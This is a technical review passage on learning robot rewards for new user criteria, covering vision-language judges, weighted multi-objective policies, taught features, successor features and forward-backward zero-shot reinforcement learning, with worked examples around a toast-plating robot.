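People describe judges that read text as "open vocabulary", which can mean either that the model accepts any words or that its scores are accurate for any words. The VLM judges accept any words by design, but their accuracy depends largely on what their training labels measured.

Under Lee and colleagues' scoring rules, annotating models judge only the final state and ignore time limits. Every complete demonstration receives a 5, however jerkily or noisily the robot moved. A robot that drops the toast, picks it up and then plates it would get the same 5 as one that plates it smoothly. Training on these scores thus teaches the reward model to disregard how the robot performs a task, unless the instruction describes it. For instance, the rules distinguish sliding an object from lifting it when the task description depends on the difference.

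Wu and colleagues' labels leave out manner in another way. The researchers rescale every video to run from 0 to 1, so a ten-second attempt and a forty-second attempt receive the same sequence of labels, which removes speed from the supervision. The labels for a clumsy demonstration also rise to 1.0, as long as it belongs to the collection of successful ones.

Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that this focus is common. They list tests of whether scores match progress labels, follow the right order and depend on the instruction. They also list tests on unfamiliar tasks, objects, viewpoints and robots, but none on unfamiliar criteria for the manner in which a robot does a task. The survey is about progress, though, so work on manner may lie outside its scope. They do mention studies in which people compare attempts or mark undesirable behaviour, and they note that people can judge things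 that automatic labels tend to miss, such as whether contact is acceptable.

ROSETTA comes closest to a test on held-out criteria, since its language models weren't trained on the annotators' preferences. The results make it plausible that a sentence about how a robot should do a task can be turned into a useful reward when the relevant quantity is already a variable. They don't show whether a model that watches video can score an unfamiliar criterion.

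Researchers could test this directly with the toast data by removing every judgement about hygiene, retraining the reward model, and checking how often its scores for "hygiene" agree with the annotators' choices. Guessing would agree 50% of the time. They should also check how well the model's scores for other criteria, such as quality of plating, predict the same choices. If those scores do equally well, asking the model about hygiene specifically has not improved its predictions.

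### How a judge gets a new criterion wrong

A reward model with no useful training on a criterion may score overall success instead. Suppose someone asks it to rate how quietly a robot closed a drawer. If the attempts that close the drawer also tend to be the quiet ones, a score for success will look like a score for quietness. The mistake shows only when the model compares two successful attempts, one quiet and one noisy.

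Even on ordinary tasks, models sometimes describe what usually happens instead of what happened. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the robot failed to grip the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model correctly listed the objects on the table but said the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model filled in a typical story from partial evidence. A typical story about a robot handling a glass presumably includes handling it carefully, so the same error could also inflate scores for care.

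A reward model can also rely on a cue that merely accompanies the criterion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot choosing a box to store toys in. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so a reward model can predict all of these choices from colour alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then score the small one higher because it is red.

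Some criteria depend on things the reward model's input doesn't show. Most crumbs are too small to see in the toast system's low-resolution images. Wu and colleagues' progress model receives the current frame, sometimes with the first frame of the attempt, which can't show whether the arm is moving smoothly. A judge that receives one frame per second will miss most brief jerks, since a jerk lasting a fifth of a second has only a one-in-five chance of coinciding with a frame. These video judges receive no sound, and they can detect force only when it visibly moves or deforms something.

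Zhang and colleagues recommend combining images with joint measurements, force and touch. Joint measurements would help with judging speed and smoothness, which a program can calculate from the arm's recorded positions. Judging noise would require a microphone, and detecting crumbs would require a sharper or closer camera.

A judge will return a number even when it has no evidence, unless trained not to. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low. Some benchmarks now test whether models can detect when a video has too little information to judge progress. The same ability would be useful for new criteria. For example, a judge should not score quietness from a video with no audio track.

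### Using people's reasons to remove false cues

Hwang and colleagues ask annotators to give a reason for each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". They then train the reward model to attribute the choice to that reason.

A fixed language model turns the task description into a list of numbers $\theta$ and the reason into another list $\psi$. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a third list $\phi$, of the same length. The trajectory's score is $\phi \cdot \theta$, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

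$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The score then splits into $\phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$, the part the stated reason accounts for, and a remainder, $\phi_{\perp} \cdot \theta$. The first training penalty applies the Bradley-Terry penalty only to the first part. The second grows with the difference between the two trajectories' remainders. A softer version requires only that the reason account for more of the difference in score between the trajectories than the remainder does. The third penalty keeps $\phi_{\parallel} \cdot \theta$ from making up the whole score.

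A toy case with two numbers per trajectory shows the effect. Let the first number represent size and the second colour, let the reason point along the first, and let $\theta$ be (0.8, 0.6). A network without the penalties might give these values:

| Box picked up | Size, colour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Large red | 2, 2 | 2.8 |
| Small blue | 1, 0 | 0.8 |
| Large blue | 2, 0 | 1.6 |
| Small red | 1, 2 | 2.0 |

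It ranks the training pair in the first two rows correctly but gets the new pair in the last two rows wrong. The second penalty pushes the network towards giving both boxes in a comparison the same value in the colour position. If that value is 1, every large box scores 2.2 and every small one 1.4, regardless of colour.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task in which the colours swap after training, and on a set of tasks with one held out of training. They report reward accuracy up to 1.5 times that of the comparison methods when such associations change, and twice the policy performance on new tasks. The transfer relies on reasons that recur between tasks, such as avoiding collisions, so it shows a known criterion carrying over to a new task. For a reason that no annotator has ever given, the language model would still supply a direction, but the network would not have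 been trained to match the right feature of the trajectory to it.

The remedy can also make the model worse at judging criteria that people add later, because it trains the model to treat whatever the annotator didn't mention as irrelevant. Colour, for example, is irrelevant to someone who only wants a large toy box. If that person later decides that the box should match the curtains, colour matters, but the model may have learned to ignore it.

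### Training a robot against a wrong judge

A judge that makes occasional mistakes may still be useful for sorting old videos, but the same mistakes do more damage when the judge supplies the reward, especially if the robot rarely does what the user wants.

Suppose a robot leaves the table tidy in 10 of 100 attempts. The judge gives top marks to 9 of those 10, but also to 18 of the 90 attempts that leave crumbs, so two thirds of the attempts with top marks are untidy. If half of the robot's attempts were tidy, a judge with the same error rates would give top marks to 45 tidy attempts and 10 untidy ones. A new criterion is often like the first case, because nobody has yet trained the robot to meet it. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by steering the robot towards the kind of untidy attempt that the judge overrates.

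Wu and colleagues found that a poor judge can make a real robot perform worse. They collected 60 attempts per task, had a model score them, and retrained the policy mainly on the high-scoring ones. When an untrained VLM did the scoring, success at opening a drawer fell from 28 in 60 to 11, whereas it rose to 37 with their trained progress model. But on pulling a tissue from its box, the untrained VLM raised success from 5 in 60 to 57, slightly more than the trained model's 53. It would have been hard to predict the untrained VLM's effect on one task from its effect on the other.

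They also compared published judges in simulation, using each one's scores as the reward for further training of the same policy:

| Reward used for further training | Success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Two of the judges left the policy slightly worse than before. The comparison is rough, with a single training run per judge and differences of a few points. The judges also had to give a score every ten steps, whereas Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to grade finished attempts. That mismatch may explain why RoboReward did so much better in their own experiment.

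One remedy is to show the reward model more kinds of failure. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) edit images from successful attempts so that the robot appears to grasp at nothing, fail to let go or handle the wrong object. A frame 60% of the way through a successful attempt scores 0.6, and its edited version scores −0.6. The reward model also receives earlier frames, because two moments can look alike even when different events led to them. A robot trained with this reward completed 71 of 80 insertions.

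Xu and colleagues also make harmless edits, such as changing the background or adding irrelevant objects to the scene, and keep the original score of 0.6 for these. This makes the reward model more robust, but it has the same drawback as Hwang and colleagues' method. If crumbs on the table count as irrelevant objects during training, the model learns to give a messy table and a clean one the same score.

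Their way of using the scores limits the harm a wrong judge can do. At each step, the robot receives the ordinary task reward plus the change in the judge's score:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\hat{\Phi}_{t+1} - \hat{\Phi}_t$$

Here $\hat{\Phi}_t$ is the judge's progress score at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When we add these terms over a whole attempt, all the scores cancel except the first and last. Both are fixed at zero, so the judge can speed up or slow down learning but can't change which policy is best. This also means that if a new criterion, such as one about crumbs, affects only the judge's score and not the task reward, the best policy will be the same whether or not the user cares about it. To change what the robot aims for, the new score has to enter the task reward, where its errors count in full.

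It therefore makes sense to check a judge before relying on it. Lee and colleagues found that, in simulation, a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with how well policies trained with it performed. For a new criterion, people could compare a few dozen pairs of stored attempts and see how often the judge agrees with them. They would need to repeat the check on fresh attempts during training, because the robot may find ways of earning high scores that don't appear in the stored attempts.

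## Can a new criterion be expressed through the old ones?

Even a perfect judge leaves the policy unchanged. The easiest way to make a robot act on a new request is to translate it into settings of the axes the policy already has. For example, if a user says a child is asleep, a robot with an axis for avoiding collisions can give that axis more weight and bump into fewer things.

### Choosing the weights for the user

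The example of the sleeping child comes from *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), in which Hwang, Weihs and colleagues trained a simulated robot to find objects, such as an apple, in unfamiliar houses. Their policy has five axes: finishing quickly, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety, which means avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck.

The researchers trained it as a preference-conditioned policy, with five new random weights for each episode, none of them negative, that summed to one. After 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, they froze the policy. Adapting it to a user then only meant finding five numbers, and they tried three sources for them:

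- *A demonstration.* The user steers the robot through the task once. The system searches for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions.
- *Comparisons.* The user says which of two attempts is better. The Bradley-Terry formula applies as before, with $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ as each attempt's score, and only the weights are unknown. The researchers also had users compare two groups of attempts, each made with one setting of the weights, because the differences are then easier to see.
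- *Language.* ChatGPT receives the definitions of the axes and the user's request, and returns the weights.

| What the user provides | Similarity to experts' weights | Preferred in its own scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single attempts | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |
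| One request, translated by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60% |

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of weights have the same proportions. For the last column, five participants read a scenario and chose between an attempt made for that scenario and one made for a different scenario. Random choices would give 50%, so even the best method did only moderately well.

ChatGPT's similarity of 0.61 is less impressive than it looks, because weights that ignore the request can score about as high. Each scenario emphasised one or two of the five axes, and equal weights on all five have a similarity of 0.45 to weights that count only one axis and 0.63 to weights split evenly between two. Still, the participants' choices suggest that ChatGPT captured part of the request, and newer language models would probably do better.

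Changing the weights did change the frozen policy's behavior. When safety counted four times as much as each other axis, the safety score rose from 0.77 to 0.83, but the robot found the object in 50% of episodes instead of 60%. Translating "quiet" as "safe" also changes the request. A robot can avoid every collision and still drive noisily past the bedroom door, and none of the five axes would make it take another route.

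*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal et al., 2026) uses language models to set a policy's weights while a real robot drives. The policy has four weights, each between 0 and 1, for short routes, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and speed. A vision-language model describes the camera image, including the type of room, the lighting and whether anyone is there. A language model turns the user's remarks into written rules for particular situations, such as moving more slowly in dim light. A second language model sets the weights based on the description and the rules. Users can read and edit the rules.

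The researchers chose the correct weights by hand for 27 scenes. On these scenes, the best of four language models had an average error of 0.10 and the worst 0.44. On the real robot, asking for more distance from people raised the average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a kitchen, over five runs each.

Other results show how translation can go wrong. When the researchers asked for efficiency in the kitchen, the robot's path shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. At those speeds, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14. The efficiency axis concerns path length, but a user who asks for efficiency may well mean time. In a supermarket, the researchers asked the robot to keep away from fragile glass bottles. The policy has one weight for distance from all obstacles, so the robot can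 be more cautious while bottles are in view but can't give a bottle more room than a cardboard box.

The translation is also slow. Describing the scene takes about 9.6 seconds, and choosing the weights takes another 3.3. The policy keeps running, so at 0.2 metres per second the robot covers about 2.6 metres before the new weights arrive. The ordinary routes in these experiments were 2.3 to 3.3 metres long. If someone walks in halfway, the robot may reach its goal before it starts to keep its distance from them.

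In a separate study, 24 people stated their own preferences and mostly gave high ratings to the rules the system wrote. But Sethuraman and colleagues had instructed them to comment on routes, distances and speed, so the study didn't test requests that the four weights don't cover. An earlier version of the policy had weights only for efficiency and distance from people, and the researchers had to extend the policy to let users ask about obstacles and speed.

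*MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) applies the same kind of translation to a VLA that controls a simulated arm. A language model splits "Open the drawer carefully" into the task of opening the drawer and weights of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety, which here means gentle, smooth movement. This works well if the drawer is full of glasses. But if the user said "carefully" because a lamp stands in the way, the arm may move smoothly and still knock it over.

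### How much a translation can lose

The loss depends on how closely a weighted sum of the old axes can match the new criterion. Let $r^*$ be a reward that measures the new criterion at every step, and let $\hat{r} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ be the weighted sum closest to it. Assume the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every situation the robot is in and every action it takes.

Write $J^*(\pi)$ and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under each reward. A difference of $\varepsilon$ at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t \varepsilon$, so the two returns of the same policy differ by at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the new criterion and $\hat{\pi}$ the best policy for the weighted sum. Then

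$$J^*(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat{J}(\pi^*) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; J^*(\hat{\pi}) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The outer steps replace one reward with the other while keeping the policy the same. The middle step holds because no policy does better than $\hat{\pi}$ on the weighted sum. Optimizing the weighted sum instead of the new criterion therefore lowers the return on the new criterion by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

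With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the loss is at most 10, and it can be that large. Suppose two ways of carrying a tray have rewards of 0.45 and 0.55 per step, but the weighted sum gives both 0.50. The policy may then choose the worse one and lose 0.10 at every step.

The bound requires a close match everywhere. A close match on average isn't enough, because training can exploit a weighted sum's errors just as it exploits a judge's. The bound also becomes useless quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it allows a loss of 100, the maximum possible. Any reward between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a constant 0.5, and a constant reward gives the robot no information about what to do.

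In practice there are further losses. The derivation assumes that the policy is optimal for its weights and that those weights are the right ones. Neither is likely to be exactly true of a trained network that gets its weights from a language model.

### A simple criterion with no good translation

For example, a two-handed robot might carry a tray under a policy with one axis for each hand. Each axis scores 1 if that hand is on the tray and 0 if it isn't. A user might want the robot to use exactly one hand, so that the other is free to open doors.

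One natural way to choose the weights is least squares, which minimises the total squared error over the possible cases. Here there are four, and we can treat them as equally likely:

| Left hand | Right hand | Exactly one hand | Weighted sum | Weighted sum plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The hands are interchangeable, so both get the same weight $a$. The total squared error is $2(1-a)^2 + (2a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 1/3$. With this weight, using both hands gets the highest score, 2/3. The policy therefore puts both hands on the tray and scores 0 on the user's criterion.

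Adding a constant to the fit makes it more accurate but no more useful. The best weights are then zero and the constant is 1/2, so all four cases get the same score and the policy gets no guidance.

No other weights can reproduce the user's ranking either, because the right hand's weight would have to be negative to rate the left hand alone above both hands, and positive to rate the right hand alone above no hands. An expert could make the robot carry the tray in its left hand by setting a weight of 1 for the left hand and −1 for the right. But if the left hand is busy, those weights rate using the right hand below not carrying the tray at all. A policy like the one Hwang and colleagues trained also doesn't accept negative weights.

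A third score that is 1 when both hands are on the tray and 0 otherwise would solve the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the sum then matches the new criterion in all four cases. But someone has to add this score to the robot's list before it can be used.

### Teaching a missing feature by moving the arm

Reward learning researchers call the quantities in such a sum "features". In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let a person teach a robot arm a new feature by guiding the arm through a few short movements.

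In one example, the arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside to avoid a spill. The robot's existing features don't include distance from the laptop, so changing their weights can't explain the push. (A later section discusses how a robot can detect this.) The person then provides several feature traces. For each one, they place the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The feature should weaken steadily along the way, but the person usually doesn't have to give it a numerical value. Traces that start at different heights and go in different directions work best.

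Every earlier position in a trace should have at least as much of the feature as every later one, so a trace with 31 recorded positions gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. A penalty pushes the starting points of all traces towards one common value and the end points towards another. Without it, the network could rank the positions correctly within each trace but place the traces on different scales.

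The new feature starts with a weight of zero in the weighted sum. The robot then uses the person's original push to adjust the weight, and works out a new path. The criterion affects the arm's movements straight away because the arm relies on a planner, a program that searches for the path with the highest reward. Torne and colleagues' toast robot has no such planner. Its policy would need more training before it could use the feature, unless it had been prepared for arbitrary rewards, as the next section describes. However, the planner requires the positions of the objects, which Bobu and colleagues assumed were already known.

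A longer paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), reports how many traces the method needs. Four were enough to teach the network simple features, such as the distance from a laptop or the height above a table. Ten taught it only the general shape of a more complex feature, which was meant to keep the arm from passing over either of two objects and, less strictly, between them.

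The researchers then compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the whole task, on tasks with one feature missing. With up to ten traces or ten demonstrations, the reward learned with the taught feature was always closer to the true one, although the demonstrations contained about twice as many data points. A demonstration shows the result of several criteria at once, so the learner has to work out both what matters and how much. A trace isolates a single criterion and covers bad positions that a good demonstration avoids, such as directly above the laptop.

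Twelve people with technical backgrounds who were new to the method taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, giving ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. When the robot lacked one feature, rewards built from the novices' features were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot started with no features, the novices' features gave no reliable advantage. The comparison favoured the demonstrations, since they came from experts using real hardware. Still, the results give better support for adding a criterion to a list that already works than for having novices build the whole list.

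The participants taught features that the experimenters had described to them, so we don't know whether people could teach a feature they had only noticed themselves. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as comfort may be too abstract to teach this way, because the person wouldn't know how to show it. They also expect people to find abrupt features cumbersome to teach, and having both hands on the tray would be one of these. The network receives mainly the positions of the arm's joints and of known objects, so no number of traces would teach it about crumbs or noise.

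### Inferring what matters from a change in behaviour

People sometimes reveal a preference without naming it or meaning to teach it. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for pairs of demonstrations in which a person behaved differently under the same instruction. In one example, where the instruction is to throw away a can, the person steers the robot straight ahead when there is a shirt on the floor but steers it around a drill.

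The system prompts GPT-4 with descriptions of the two scenes and the fact that the behaviour changed. GPT-4 proposes preferences that would explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the system asks the person to state the preference in a sentence.

GPT-4 then uses the preference to select the relevant objects in a scene. In the simulated experiments, the system replaces the camera image with a mask that marks only the pixels of those objects, and the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations from these masks. A drill and a laptop look different in a photograph, but in a mask each is a marked area. This helps the policy apply a detour learned around one to the other.

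The researchers tested nine simulated scenarios, such as picking up only ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a hot stove. A program supplied 20 demonstrations for each, half with the relevant feature and half without it. The method tended to do better than masks based on the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios.

A study with 12 participants also tested personal preferences, such as a favourite food, which GPT-4 could hardly guess. Asking for the preference led to significantly more successful policies than relying on the instruction alone. Participants found stating a preference less effortful and less frustrating than picking the relevant features from a list.

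The researchers used a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to demonstrate walking over a shirt and avoiding a drill. The robot then walked over trousers and avoided a laptop, neither of which had appeared in the demonstrations. Most failures occurred when the captioning software found an object but couldn't describe it properly.

The new preference is still selected from features the system can already label. In simulation, these included up to 48 kinds of object and 17 colours and textures. "Avoid electronics" works because the software can already label drills and laptops. Peng and colleagues also train the policy after the system has identified the preference, so their method requires more training than changing a few weights on a finished policy.

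## Can a policy be prepared for objectives that nobody has named yet?

The robot arm in Bobu and colleagues' work could use a newly taught feature at once because a planner searched for a new path. A trained policy has no planner, so it needs another way to turn a new reward into movement. One option is to train the policy in advance for rewards that nobody has written down yet.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to prepare a robot for objectives that are named only after training. During training, the robot learns where its actions lead, without a reward for any particular task. When someone later supplies a reward function, the system has to produce a good policy immediately, with no practice attempts. The definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) rules out both further training and planning at that point.

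Ollivier (2025) points out in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that, with unlimited computing power, one could simply compute the best policy for every possible reward beforehand and then look up the right one. There are infinitely many possible rewards, so practical methods rely on a fact that holds for all of them, which is that a given policy takes the robot to the same places whatever those places turn out to be worth.

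### Separating where the robot goes from what it earns

For a given policy $\pi$, the successor representation $M^\pi(s, s^+)$ is the expected number of visits to situation $s^+$ after starting in $s$, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected return is then a sum of visits times rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s^+} M^\pi(s, s^+)\, r(s^+)$$

Suppose the toast can be in three places: over the tray, over the bare table or over the plate. On the direct route it crosses the table in one step. On the other route the arm first slides the plate up against the tray, so the toast stays over the tray for three steps and never passes over bare table. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit counts are:

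| Route | Tray | Bare table | Plate | Return if plate = 1 | Return if plate = 1, table = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Plate moved first | 2.71 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

If only the plate matters, the direct route is better. If the user then objects to crumbs on the table, the system can apply a penalty of 2 for every moment the toast is over it and repeat the multiplication. The second route now scores higher, and the robot hasn't had to try anything new.

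This only compares policies the robot already has. A technique called generalised policy improvement can also combine them. In each situation, the robot takes the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies, so it can switch between policies as it goes. The combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy, but it may still be far from the best possible policy for the new reward.

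### Successor features

A robot arm can be in so many positions that it can't keep a separate count for each. Successor features count something coarser. A function $\phi$ describes each step by a short list of features, such as the arm's speed and its distance from the table, and the system learns the expected discounted sum of each feature:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

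If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = \phi \cdot w$, the weights can move outside the expectation. The return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy, usually written $Q$, is therefore

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

Universal successor features extend this to many policies. A single network takes the weights $w$ as input and learns the feature sums for the policy that is best for those weights. Given a new reward, the system scores stored transitions (single steps from the data) with it, finds the weights that fit those scores by least squares, and runs the corresponding policy.

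The method works exactly only for rewards that equal a weighted sum of the features. With one feature for each hand, no weighted sum can reproduce the previous section's request for exactly one hand on the tray. When a reward is close to a weighted sum, the loss is limited by much the same bound as in the previous section.

Someone therefore has to choose the features before knowing which criteria the features will need to cover. Di Ventura and colleagues call this "the curse of $\phi$". A network can learn the features instead, but it needs its own training goal, and features that meet that goal may leave out what a user later cares about.

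### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) approximates the visit counts themselves, so it doesn't require choosing features separately. It uses two networks that output lists of numbers of the same length.

The backward network $B(s', a')$ summarises a situation and action as a possible destination. The forward network $F(s, a, z)$ summarises where the robot will go if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the policy labelled $z$. Both networks output lists of numbers, and $z$ is a list of the same length. Training makes the dot product $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s',a')$ match how often that policy will reach the destination, relative to how common the destination is in the stored data.

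To get the expected return, we multiply these relative visits by the reward and average over the stored data:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(s',a')}\big[F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s',a')\; r(s',a')\big] = F(s,a,z) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{(s',a')}\big[B(s',a')\; r(s',a')\big]$$

$F$ can move outside the average because it doesn't depend on the destination. What remains inside is a list of numbers that depends only on the reward. The method uses this list as the policy's label:

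$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[B(s,a)\, r(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

The vector $z$ summarises the reward as an average of destinations, weighted by their rewards, and also selects the policy. Training makes the policy labelled $z$ choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$.

In the toast example, suppose the three places are equally common in the data and $B$ represents each place as a vector with a 1 in that place's position and 0 elsewhere. The reward for avoiding crumbs, with −2 for the table and 1 for the plate, gives $z = (0, -2/3, 1/3)$. For the direct route, $F$ is three times the visit counts, or $(3, 2.7, 24.3)$. The dot product of $F$ and $z$ is 6.3, the value listed in the table of results.

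Adapting the policy to a new criterion then takes one pass over the data. The system scores a sample of stored transitions, multiplies each score by the matching $B$, averages the products to get $z$, and gives $z$ to the policy. No network weights change. In principle this works for any bounded reward, provided the lists are long enough and the training is exact.

### A hopping robot gets a third objective

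Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the forward-backward method to problems with several objectives and named the result MORL-FB. They trained a simulated hopping robot with two objectives, forward speed and low control effort. Then, without retraining, they evaluated it on a version that also rewards jump height, and on another that rewards upward speed as well.

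The main measure is the average weighted score over randomly chosen weights. The table also includes two established methods that had the height reward throughout training.

| Method | Objectives in training | Score on three | Score on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORL-FB | Two | 1,770 | 1,590 |
| Plain forward-backward | Two | 20 | 60 |
| MORL-FB | Three | 2,360 | not reported |
| Q-Pensieve | Three | 1,820 | not reported |
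| PD-MORL | Three | 1,290 | not reported |

The policy never trained on jump height scored 75% as high as the one trained on all three objectives. It nearly matched Q-Pensieve and beat PD-MORL, although a version of PD-MORL with extra pretraining reached 2,260. With four objectives, there is no score for a policy trained on all of them, so we can't tell how much the policy lost by not being trained on all four.

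The 75% is approximate. Chen and colleagues list 300 as their usual length for $z$, but in a separate comparison on this task, MORL-FB scored 2,360 with a length of 150 and 2,010 with 300. The transferred policy reached 88% of the lower score.

It is harder to tell how well the robot responded to the new objective. Speed and effort still count towards the score, so a policy that ignored height would keep part of it, and a robot that hops forward leaves the ground even without a height reward. A useful control would be to compute $z$ from speed and effort alone and score the same policy on all three objectives. If that score also came close to 1,770, including the height reward in $z$ would have made little difference.

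The comparison with the plain method doesn't settle this either. Plain forward-backward learning scored only 10 when the researchers trained it on the three-objective task itself, so its failure to transfer is mostly evidence that it had not learned to control the hopper.

### Why the plain method did badly

The hopper has to collect its own data, and what it learns depends on what it tries. The plain method draws each $z$ at random from a normal distribution, and most of these labels correspond to rewards unlike anything a user would ask for. The robot spends its three million training steps on behaviour that is mostly irrelevant to hopping fast or saving effort. Chen and colleagues made three changes:

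1. *Exploration guided by the known objectives.* They draw random weights for speed and effort, compute the $z$ for that weighted reward and let the corresponding policy collect data.

2. *Small samples for computing $z$.* With two objectives and weights that sum to one, the exact labels all lie on a single line segment (before rescaling) in a space of 300 dimensions. Estimating each label from a small random batch of transitions scatters them around the segment. The policy therefore also practises for rewards near the ones it was given.

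3. *Real rewards in training.* An additional penalty compares the predicted return with the reward the robot actually received plus the prediction for the next step. The plain method has no observed rewards, so it has to construct a substitute from $z$.

The third change made the most difference in the tests where they removed one component at a time:

| Version of MORL-FB | Hopper, three objectives | Four-legged "ant", three objectives |
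|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2,360 | 3,430 |
| Without guided exploration | 2,030 | 1,230 |
| Without the penalty on real rewards | 330 | −1,010 |

The original penalty, which trains $F$ and $B$ to predict visits, is still necessary. In a separate set of runs on the ant, removing it lowered the score from 3,930 to 1,370.

The successful version therefore relies heavily on rewards for the known objectives, which probably prepares it best for criteria that call for similar behaviour. For example, jumping higher is close to what a hopper does when it moves forward. Landing softly or standing still might be harder, because exploration guided by speed and effort may produce few examples of either.

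Separating the robot's movements from their rewards also seems to help with known objectives. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with only four weight settings, one for each objective alone and one with all three equal. When they tested the policies on the full range of weights, MORL-FB's score on the hopper fell from 2,360 to 2,260, and PD-MORL's fell from 1,290 to 1,050.

### Someone still has to score the stored data

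Computing $z$ requires a reward for every transition in the sample. For jump height, a few lines of code can read the reward from the simulator. For "keep crumbs off the table", the system needs another way to assign rewards, such as the language-conditioned reward models discussed earlier. Such a model could score the stored images against the sentence, and the average over the sample would give the $z$ that directs the arm. The quality of the movement would then depend on the reward model.

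Some of the judge's mistakes would matter more than others. If its score is the true reward plus an error $e$, the label becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[B\,(r + e)] = \mathbb{E}[B\,r] + \mathbb{E}[B\,e].$$

Averaging over 10,000 transitions shrinks the effect of errors that are independent of the situation about a hundredfold, but errors that depend on the situation remain. If the judge scores a transition too highly whenever the plate fills the picture, $z$ will shift towards a policy that keeps the gripper close to the plate.

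The reward also has to depend only on the current situation and action. Hygiene in the toast task doesn't fit this, because it depends on whether the gripper touched the bread earlier. The state would need to include a record of what had happened, and if a judge gives one score for a whole attempt, that score would need to be divided among the steps.

Di Ventura and colleagues describe another approach, Functional Reward Encoding, which uses a transformer network to compress a set of situations and their rewards into $z$. A person could in principle supply these rewards by labeling some frames as tidy or untidy. The system learns this compression from invented rewards, including goals to reach, weighted sums and the outputs of random neural networks. How well it would handle a real criterion depends on whether the invented rewards resemble it.

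### Behaviour that the data lacks

Forward-backward methods can also learn from stored data alone, as the toast policy did. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that when they do, they overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. The data contains no results for these actions, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too high, and the policy chooses whichever action has the highest estimate.

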